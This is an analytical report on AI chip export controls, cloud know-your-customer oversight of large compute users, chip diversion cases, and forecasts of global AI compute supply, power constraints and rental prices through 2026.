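Export controls are the most common reason. American law treats a Chinese company's computing differently depending on how the company gets it.

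| How a Chinese company gets the computing | US licence requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Someone ships advanced chips to China | Since October 2022 |
| Someone sells them to the company, or to its subsidiary, in another country | Since November 2023 |
| The company rents them in another country | Since November 19, 2026, above a size limit |

The Commerce Department restated the rule on foreign subsidiaries in May 2026, as Tolomia (2026) reports. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decided in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that export rules don't cover cloud computing. A Chinese lab could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally buy there.

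BIS began to narrow this gap in May 2025. It warned that a data centre might need a licence if it trained AI models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard. It was concerned about models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A news report that a Chinese company used Nvidia chips abroad before November 2026 is not evidence of smuggling, because the company may have been a cloud customer.

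Regulators also want to know about large training runs that nobody has declared. California's and the European Union's rules apply above certain amounts of training computation, but they depend on developers to declare their runs. If a developer doesn't, its chip supplier is the most likely to notice.

A regulator who relies on the buyer's name can also end up questioning the wrong company. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from CoreWeave and may pass it on to OpenAI. In that case, neither CoreWeave nor Microsoft could tell the regulator much about what OpenAI trains on it.

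### What each party can see

| Party | What it can check | What it usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | The buyer, the model and number of chips, the delivery address | Who rents the chips later, and for what |
| Cloud provider | Who signs and pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long | The customer's own customers, and its use of other clouds |
| Government | Licence applications, customs records, company registers, and records it can demand from the other two | Records held abroad, and anything it doesn't ask for |

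Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers, so the company that makes the last sale often knows more about the destination than Nvidia does. Nvidia has tried to learn where its chips go by using software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify a chip's identity and location. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Even a reliable location wouldn't identify the user, because a chip in Singapore can serve a customer anywhere.

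A cloud provider is better placed to see how a customer uses the chips. It bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows roughly how much computing each customer has bought. *Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, argues that providers can also often tell a large training run from inference without reading the customer's data. Training keeps the chips steadily busy, while the load from inference rises and falls with users' daily activity.

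That distinction has become less reliable since 2024, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Chip-hours are still good evidence of how much computing the customer could have done.

Only a government can combine these records. It can compare the seller's delivery address with the cloud provider's customer list and ask the local electricity company whether the site has enough power to run the machines.

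### Commerce's warning signs

The Commerce Department's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, May 2025) lists warning signs for companies that sell AI chips. *Diversion* means that goods reach a user or country that the seller's licence or the law doesn't allow. The law firms Crowell & Moring and Reed Smith describe several of the signs, and this table adds innocent explanations and suggested checks to their descriptions.

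| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Useful check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No final delivery or installation address | The buyer builds servers for other companies | Ask who buys the finished servers |
| The data centre can't confirm that it has the infrastructure | Construction isn't finished | Compare its power supply with the order |
| A sudden jump in orders | The buyer has signed a large customer | Ask for evidence of the contract |
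| A residential address | A new company registered at its founder's home | Find out who owns it and where the chips will go |

A jump in orders is weak evidence of a problem in this industry, where even CoreWeave's quarterly growth rose fivefold within half a year. An order for hundreds of racks with an address in a block of flats is stronger evidence.

The infrastructure check is probably the most useful because it gives a number. Suppose a year-old company orders 2,000 GB200s for a site in Malaysia. The chips would cost up to $100 million and draw about 4.2 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the site has a one-megawatt connection, it could run fewer than 500. Before shipping any, the seller should find out where the rest would go.

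A seller can't protect itself by not asking who the final user is. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and Reed Smith warns its clients against "self-blinding". A seller that sees a warning sign should ask for an explanation, keep a record of the answer, and hold the shipment if the answer doesn't make sense.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

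BIS published its rule on rented chips on November 19, 2026, effective the same day. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which lists countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore also covers data centres that serve a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

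Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

> One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
>
> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H100. About 300 GB200s, a little more than four racks, have the same TPP.

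This limit is small by the standards of AI developers. Hardware at the limit draws about 1.1 megawatts and would cost roughly $10 million a year to rent at $1.50 an hour per H100. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 758 H800s would have taken about five months instead of two. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take more than ten years at 20% utilisation. MiniMax's research alone used 7 to 15 times the limit in 2025. Any Chinese lab that trains general-purpose models mainly on rented foreign chips will therefore probably need its provider to have a licence, though a lab that only adapts an open model may not.

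The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A lab that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend therefore exceeds the limit, while a lab that rents 700 for two years does not, even though it gets hundreds of times as much computing.

Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one. How to count several Chinese customers at the same site is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing provided to "companies", while Wiley writes of "an entity". If all these customers' capacity is added together, a data centre with ten small Chinese clients could need a licence even though none of them rents much. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting, before January 19, 2027, on the threshold and how capacity is added up.

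Several other provisions determine who has to act:

- The rule covers changes of use. An owner that bought its chips legally and later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence too.
- It also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
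- BIS will decide on applications case by case, so a licence requirement isn't a ban.

The rule's main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This matters for a company like ByteDance, which runs TikTok's recommendations but also develops language models. Both kinds of system can run on the same GPUs, so a data centre that relies on the exception needs a way to confirm what its GPUs are used for throughout the contract.

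BIS describes the rule as aimed at overseas data centres, so it doesn't appear to require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, because those chips never leave the country. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The 2,000 GB200s for Malaysia would therefore need a licence unless the buyer was American and the reports were filed. An American buyer would still have to track how many of the chips Chinese companies were renting, because about 300 would put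 it over the remote-access limit.

The rule also includes statements about whether earlier rentals were legal, some of which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Only months before the rule, BIS had told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they didn't have to stop using chips they already held, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

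A January 2026 rule also requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test each shipment, and sales of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales for use in the United States. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the screening condition is written with cloud companies in mind. American officials will find it much harder to check customer lists in China than in the United States.

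### Diversion cases and the Senate hearing

On December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had got Nvidia hardware into China, which Nvidia had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Many of the senators' questions to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

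The table separates these claims from a case that ended in a guilty plea. The US Justice Department announced that case, against the Texas company Hao Global, in December 2025.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia hardware has been smuggled into China | Huang's testimony | Acknowledged by Nvidia's chief executive |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | A US investigation | Unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
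| Nvidia knowingly sold to a company that diverted chips | Senators' suspicions | Huang denies it, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang |
| Hao Global and its owner illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Criminal case | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

Huang told the committee that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That denial leaves open whether Nvidia should have become suspicious sooner. The Justice Department official's statement doesn't settle this either, since a company can check its customers poorly without breaking the law.

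The $160 million in the Hao Global case would buy about 7,000 H100e at about $22,500 each, roughly the price Google paid for Nvidia hardware in 2025. That is enough for a research programme like MiniMax's. But $160 million was less than a day's revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business that year, so nobody could have found the missing chips from Nvidia's sales totals. Finding them requires checks on individual buyers and shipments.

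Senator Andy Kim asked whether companies that rent out Nvidia's chips might have customers with links to China's military. Huang answered that knowing the end users was difficult because "obviously they're not my customers". The rental companies know who their customers are, or could find out, which is the main argument for regulating cloud providers as well as chip sellers.

### Making clouds verify their largest customers

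Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules make a bank establish who is behind an account. Under their scheme, a cloud provider would:

1. find out which customers use more computing than a set threshold;
2. verify who those customers are, and look for signs of fraud;
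3. keep records of their use;
4. report those that match a high-risk profile written by the government, and refuse service if the government requires it.

The threshold would be a total number of operations, which a provider can estimate from the chip-hours it bills. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to hire enough experts to run the scheme, and other countries to adopt compatible rules.

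Their strongest argument is that a cloud provider can stop a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. A licence for rented computing could also set a precise limit, such as 5,000 chips for six months. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would take business from American companies and push China to build its own supply. They suggested restricting access to large amounts of computing only for companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology.

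Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024. They proposed four jobs for cloud providers: keep AI systems secure, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Verification goes well beyond checking a customer's identity, because the provider has to judge whether the customer's account of its work matches its use of the chips.

The US government began to adopt parts of this plan and then changed course. Following a presidential order of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American clouds identify their foreign customers and report those training the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that same month, also contained warning signs for clouds whose customers train large models, according to the National Law Review. Commerce never enforced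 the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Customer checks have returned as part of export control. The November 2026 rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. It covers every company from the listed countries, which is broader than Egan and Heim recommended. But it doesn't require clouds to report large training runs by customers from other countries, such as the US, France or the UAE, so it does little to reveal undeclared runs by those customers.

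### Objections to customer verification

Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection by saying that providers already have the usage data. Providers do already have chip-hours, but sending them to a government is new. The timing and size of a training run are trade secrets, and a foreign customer may not want the American government to have them. A reporting scheme can limit the harm by collecting totals rather than data or model weights, and by requiring reports only above a high threshold.

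The cost of checking also depends largely on the threshold. At the end of 2025, the world outside the five largest developers had about 10 million working H100e. At most 13,000 customers could have had 758 H100e each, and the real number must have been much smaller because many users had far more. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100e at 20% utilisation, so at most about 300 customers outside the five could have done one. Checking a few hundred customers would cost little compared with the more than $100 million each would spend on such a run, whereas checking everyone who rents a single GPU would be expensive and find little.

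False alarms are harder to avoid because few large customers are hiding anything. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 are, and that a check catches four of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers. About 50 of the 54 customers it flags would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest customers greatly outnumber dishonest ones. The provider should respond to a first warning sign by asking the customer about it, because cutting off service would mostly punish honest customers.

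Small providers have fewer large customers to check, but they also have fewer staff to check them. A neocloud with 1,000 H100e can have only one customer above the November limit, yet it still has to understand the rule and trace that customer's owners. Shared services, such as a government office that answers ownership questions, could help. Providers might also need to exchange information about customers who use several clouds. Egan and Heim ask the government to explain how providers could do this without breaking competition law.

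The most serious gap in reporting by cloud providers is that it misses companies that own their chips. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI ran mostly on their own or their parent companies' hardware at the end of 2025, and together they had about half of the five largest developers' computing power. No outside cloud provider could have reported on that half. Egan and Heim suggest that companies with enough computing power of their own should keep the same records as a cloud provider.

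The 2023 presidential order dealt with owners more directly, by requiring companies that acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the government. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e, which is almost exactly what 20,000 GB200s provide. Now that the order is no longer in force, an American regulator who wants to find such a cluster has to start from chip sales, electricity connections and whatever the owner chooses to publish.

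## Projecting demand against what can be built

A forecast for the next year or so can start from the hardware already in use and the deliveries under way. In the second year, much depends on which new sites will have power. After that, few orders are firm, so a forecast depends on growth rates and how long suppliers can sustain them.

### How fast two developers could use up the headroom

> Share after *t* years = share today × (developers' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^*t*

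Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about 2.4 years and reaching 80% in about 4.8.

The ratio between the two growth rates matters far more than either rate alone:

| Two developers' growth | World growth | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
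| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× a year | 3× a year | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2× | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 3× | 2× | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

The starting share matters less. The two developers actually had about 18% or 24% at the end of 2025, depending on the deployment lag. In the 4× and 3× case, they would instead reach 80% in 5.2 years starting from 18%, or 4.2 years starting from 24%.

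The effect on other users would come late. In Epoch AI's example, everyone else's compute still grows 2.75-fold in the first year. It grows only 1.5-fold in the year before the two developers reach 80% of the world's compute, and nine months later they have all of it. The developers probably could not get that much, because Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run search and advertising. If half of the world's compute is unavailable, the two developers reach their limit after 3.2 years.

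### Whether the world total can keep tripling

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about three times the total a year earlier. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) cites a June estimate by JPMorgan of how many AI chips these companies ship each year. Dividing the H100e they would have to add in a year to keep the total tripling by the number of chips they ship gives the average computing power each chip would need.

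| Year | Chips shipped (JPMorgan) | H100e sold if the total triples | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10.1 million | 13 million | 1.3 |
| 2026 | 16.3 million | 40 million | 2.5 |
| 2027 | 23.3 million | 120 million | 5.2 |

The 2026 figure is plausible, since a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and a TPUv7 as 2.3. In 2027 the average chip would need to be twice as fast as a GB200, so much of the year's output would have to come from newer designs such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. If the average chip improves by only a third, the total will grow about 2.3-fold.

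An estimate based on electricity is lower for the years after that. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 136 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2026 and 316 in 2030. The estimate assumes that all 180 gigawatts of new capacity go to AI. Nvidia's chips went from about 690 H100e per megawatt to 1,210 in one generation, or about two years. At that pace, chips installed from 2027 to 2030 would average about 3,400 H100e per megawatt.

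> 180,000 megawatts × 3,400 H100e per megawatt ≈ 610 million H100e

Adding that to the roughly 48 million at the end of 2026 gives 660 million, or growth of about 1.9-fold a year. For the total to keep tripling each year until 2030, the new chips would have to average about 21,000 H100e per megawatt, nearly 18 times the figure for a GB200.

Money may be an even tighter limit. Epoch AI puts the world's AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's output. It calculates that once the leaders have used up their headroom, quadrupling compute every year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. SemiAnalysis now expects spending to grow much more slowly. Its November forecast, as reported in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), has buyers spending $627 billion on accelerators in 2027 and $796 billion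 in 2029, a rise of about 13% a year. If chips also get 30% more cost-effective each year, buyers will add about 1.5 times as much compute each year as they did the year before.

A reasonable range for growth in the world's computing capacity after 2026 is therefore 1.5 to 2.5 times a year. If the world total doubles yearly, OpenAI and Anthropic can't quadruple theirs for long. If they start from 24% of the total at the end of 2026, their combined share would reach 48% a year later and 96% at the end of 2028.

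### What holds supply back

**Chips, packaging and memory.** Chip production is still growing quickly. JPMorgan's estimates imply 43% more chips in 2027 than in 2026, and in September UBS raised its forecast for CoWoS packaging capacity. Memory is scarcer, and the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the kind mounted beside AI processors, until at least the end of 2027, according to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026). Nvidia has protected itself by buying ahead. *Wall Street May Have Lost $2.5 Trillion* (Duprey, 2026) explains that most of the $279 billion of supply commitments Nvidia reported for July 2026 were for memory.

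**Power** is the limit that chip companies themselves now stress. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that land, power and buildings "dictate timing". Morgan Stanley has published two estimates of the American shortfall that are easy to confuse:

| Period | Shortfall | Share of the power needed | Supply already subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 2028 | 32 GW | 34% | Grid power, plus turbines and fuel cells that developers may still add |
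| 2026 to 2029 | 77 GW | 48% | Existing grid capacity and generating equipment already bought |

The smaller figure comes from EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) and the larger from 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026). The reports appeared nine days apart, so the difference reflects what Morgan Stanley counted rather than a sudden change in the shortage.

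Developers can generate their own power, but they have to wait for the equipment too. In late 2025, buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five to seven years, and makers of small ones had almost sold out until 2028, according to The Information. Anthropic avoided the wait by taking over another company's order. It reportedly agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, about 5% of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. Leaving a gigawatt of GB200s idle for a year would lose a developer about $14 billion in rent at 2025 prices, so it can afford to spend a great deal to get power early.

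Skilled construction workers are also scarce. 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that the United States needs more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030. The existing workforce can install only 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas generation a year. Some projects will move abroad instead, and Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the American share of the world's compute from 60% to 55%. Slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East limit how much can move.

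Borrowing costs have risen most for neoclouds. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of about 7%, because customers with good credit ratings back it. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. On a $50,000 GB200, paying 15% instead of 7% adds about 46 cents an hour, or 14% of the 2025 rent on a long contract. A neocloud without a customer with good credit may therefore be unable to build capacity that it can rent out at a price anyone will pay.

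### Delays, and how to discount for them

李 reports that Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 in a bad case, because the approval process for its transmission line has restarted. Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke of up to 20 buildings at Abilene, but the grid can supply only eight until new lines are ready.

Chips may therefore arrive before there is power to run them. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks before it could deploy them, with about $3 billion more each month, according to August emails that Sterling describes. Amazon says keeping hardware near its sites is normal, and it hasn't disclosed how long the racks wait to be deployed.

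Local opposition stops some projects. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of cancelled American projects in 2026 where there was such opposition. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is about 7 gigawatts. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) puts the total for the second quarter alone at $68 billion. Most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, and the risk is greater for those due in 2028 or later.

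Three kinds of evidence suggest how much of a pipeline to count:

| Stage | Evidence | Share to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under construction, due in 2027 | Most such projects are progressing | 90% (a judgement) |
| Planned for 2028 | UBS considers about 30% of planned US additions at risk | 70% |
| Announced, with no firm date | One estimate is that about 35% of announced US capacity will be built | 35% or less |

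The last estimate, from EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026), is an average over thousands of planned facilities, so the percentage for a project without land or power should be lower. The figure is so low partly because some projects are counted more than once. In Texas, requests for grid connections total more than five times the state's existing electricity supply, and some applicants are considering several sites for one project.

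Suppose a cloud company has 3 gigawatts under construction, 4 planned for 2028 and 8 more announced.

> (3 × 90%) + (4 × 70%) + (8 × 35%) = 8.3 gigawatts, out of 15

The 70% is cautious, because capacity "at risk" may only be delayed. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) describes capacity that may open in 2029, a year behind schedule. A forecast for 2028 should leave it out, but a forecast for 2030 should include most of it. The range around 8.3 should be wide, since a credit squeeze or a new permit rule would affect many sites at once. An analyst who has already discounted a conditional contract because the data center isn't built yet shouldn't discount for that again.

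For a single developer, the forecast is a running sum:

> Future capacity = running now − capacity given up + (capacity due × chance it is running by then)

Anthropic may start 2027 with about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, and Broadcom has indicated demand of 5 gigawatts from it that year. If all 5 are new capacity, a third of the chips arrive too late to run before 2028, and a tenth of the rest wait for a building, about 3 of the 5 gigawatts would be running by the end of 2027. Anthropic would then have 6.5 gigawatts, compared with 8.5 if all the chips were running. Giving up its SpaceX capacity, roughly 0.9 gigawatts, would leave it with 5.6. New capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and others would add to this, so Anthropic could still reach the 7 to 8 gigawatts that OpenAI forecasts for it.

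### Rental prices in 2026

Chip rents are a useful check on claims of scarcity, because a company can't raise them just by saying that demand is unlimited. They rose by roughly 30% in the first months of 2026 and kept rising. The investor Gavin Baker described a start-up that had rented Blackwell chips for about $2 an hour and expected to pay almost $4 when it renewed seven months later (龙, in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*). Baker called this an increase of 50% to 60%, but the prices he gave nearly double.

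By early September, renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Nebius then raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026), *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

The table compares those September prices with late November ones from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two sets may come from different indexes, so small differences between them are weak evidence that prices changed.

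| Chip | Early September | November 28 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% |

The H200 now rents for 2.3 times as much as the H100, up from 1.2 times in the 2025 survey. The two chips differ mainly in their memory, so memory is probably part of the shortage. The price gap also means that a single price per H100e-hour now describes the market poorly.

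The rental market cooled in November. Parekh reports that Ornn's price for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October, and that its H200 and B200 prices were 16% and 9% below their early-November levels. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–$12. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for about $5, well below the market rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

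Part of the overhang may be temporary. The American rule on remote access is likely to send chips meant for Southeast Asia to other markets. The 50,000 H200s are only about 2% of Anthropic's fleet. A company replacing expensive short-term capacity would return chips like these even if its needs were growing. By early December, Ornn's B200 price was still $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier (中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026)).

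Rents are more reliable as evidence when the figures being compared use the same measure. In mid-October, actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An analyst who switched from the first measure to the second would see a 29% rise even if rents had not changed.

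The other is to look at long contracts, because spot prices mostly reflect the current shortage. Cape Fear Advisors find that contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts bring in $10 million to $19 million. Prices have also risen less on longer contracts. Between May and November, B200 rents rose 28% on the spot market, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If one- and two-year prices were about equal in May, the implied price of the second year rose only about 6%. Buyers and sellers apparently expect most of the shortage to pass within a year or so.

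### Scarcity or overbuilding

Epoch AI argues that the leading AI labs will use most of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025, their revenue lets them outbid other users, and rivals such as SpaceX now rent compute to them. Coding agents also use far more compute per customer than chatbots do. The argument is weaker now because Epoch AI made it in May, when Anthropic's revenue had just tripled in a quarter, and growth had slowed to 47% by the third quarter.

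Epoch AI also argues that this kind of growth can't last, because once the leaders have taken the available compute, they can grow only as fast as chip makers and builders can supply more. The limits on power and money strongly support this argument for the years from about 2028. Slower growth wouldn't stop progress, since developers would keep adding chips and could still train new models on the ones they have.

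Those who expect disappointing revenue point first to prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that hardware rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, partly because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. People used more AI but their spending slowed sharply, and the heaviest business users slowed the most, according to the payments company Ramp. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast and gave slower revenue growth at the labs as a leading reason. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that start-ups are quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented.

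Margins are being squeezed, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. According to Parekh's figures, B200 rents are up 48% since late August and Anthropic's token prices are down 49%. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At the lower token prices, that would rise to about 44 cents if Anthropic paid the full rent increase and its software got no more efficient. Serving customers would still be profitable, but much less revenue would be left for research, which uses most of Anthropic's compute.

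Baker answers that a token from an open model takes as much computing as one from a closed model, so cheap models move profit from labs to chip owners without reducing demand for chips. That is true only for models of similar size, and many cheap models cost less because they are smaller. Baker thinks the only real danger is tighter credit, but that at current rental prices the hyperscalers could fund the next few years of building from their own cash flow. Baker is a technology investor and may profit if others agree.

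| What to watch | Leaders absorb most compute | Leaders slow to the industry's pace | Revenue disappoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of working compute | Passes 30% and keeps rising | Levels off | Levels off or falls |
| Rents on two-year contracts | High | High | Falling |
| Data-centre space with power | The leaders outbid others for it | Everyone is short of it | Some stands empty |
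| Labs' revenue | Keeps up with their compute | Limited by a lack of capacity | Falls behind their commitments |
| Chips a large lab hands back | Another leading lab takes them | Any buyer takes them quickly | They find no tenant, even at lower rents |

Unsold servers can result from a shortage of power or from too few paying users. If servers pile up while rents on running chips stay high, the cause is a shortage of power. If rents also fall and powered buildings stand empty, there are too few paying users.

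As of early December 2026, the evidence best fits a supply shortage that is easing for a few months. Two-year rents were above their May level, sites were late for lack of power, and there was little sign of empty powered buildings. But the slowdown in spending is recent, and long contracts would hide a fall in demand for some time. SpaceX's chips offer an early test of demand. The 50,000 H200s become available in early 2027, and Anthropic can leave its larger SpaceX agreements in April and May of that year. If other tenants quickly take whatever Anthropic gives up at close to the old rent, demand is still ahead of supply.
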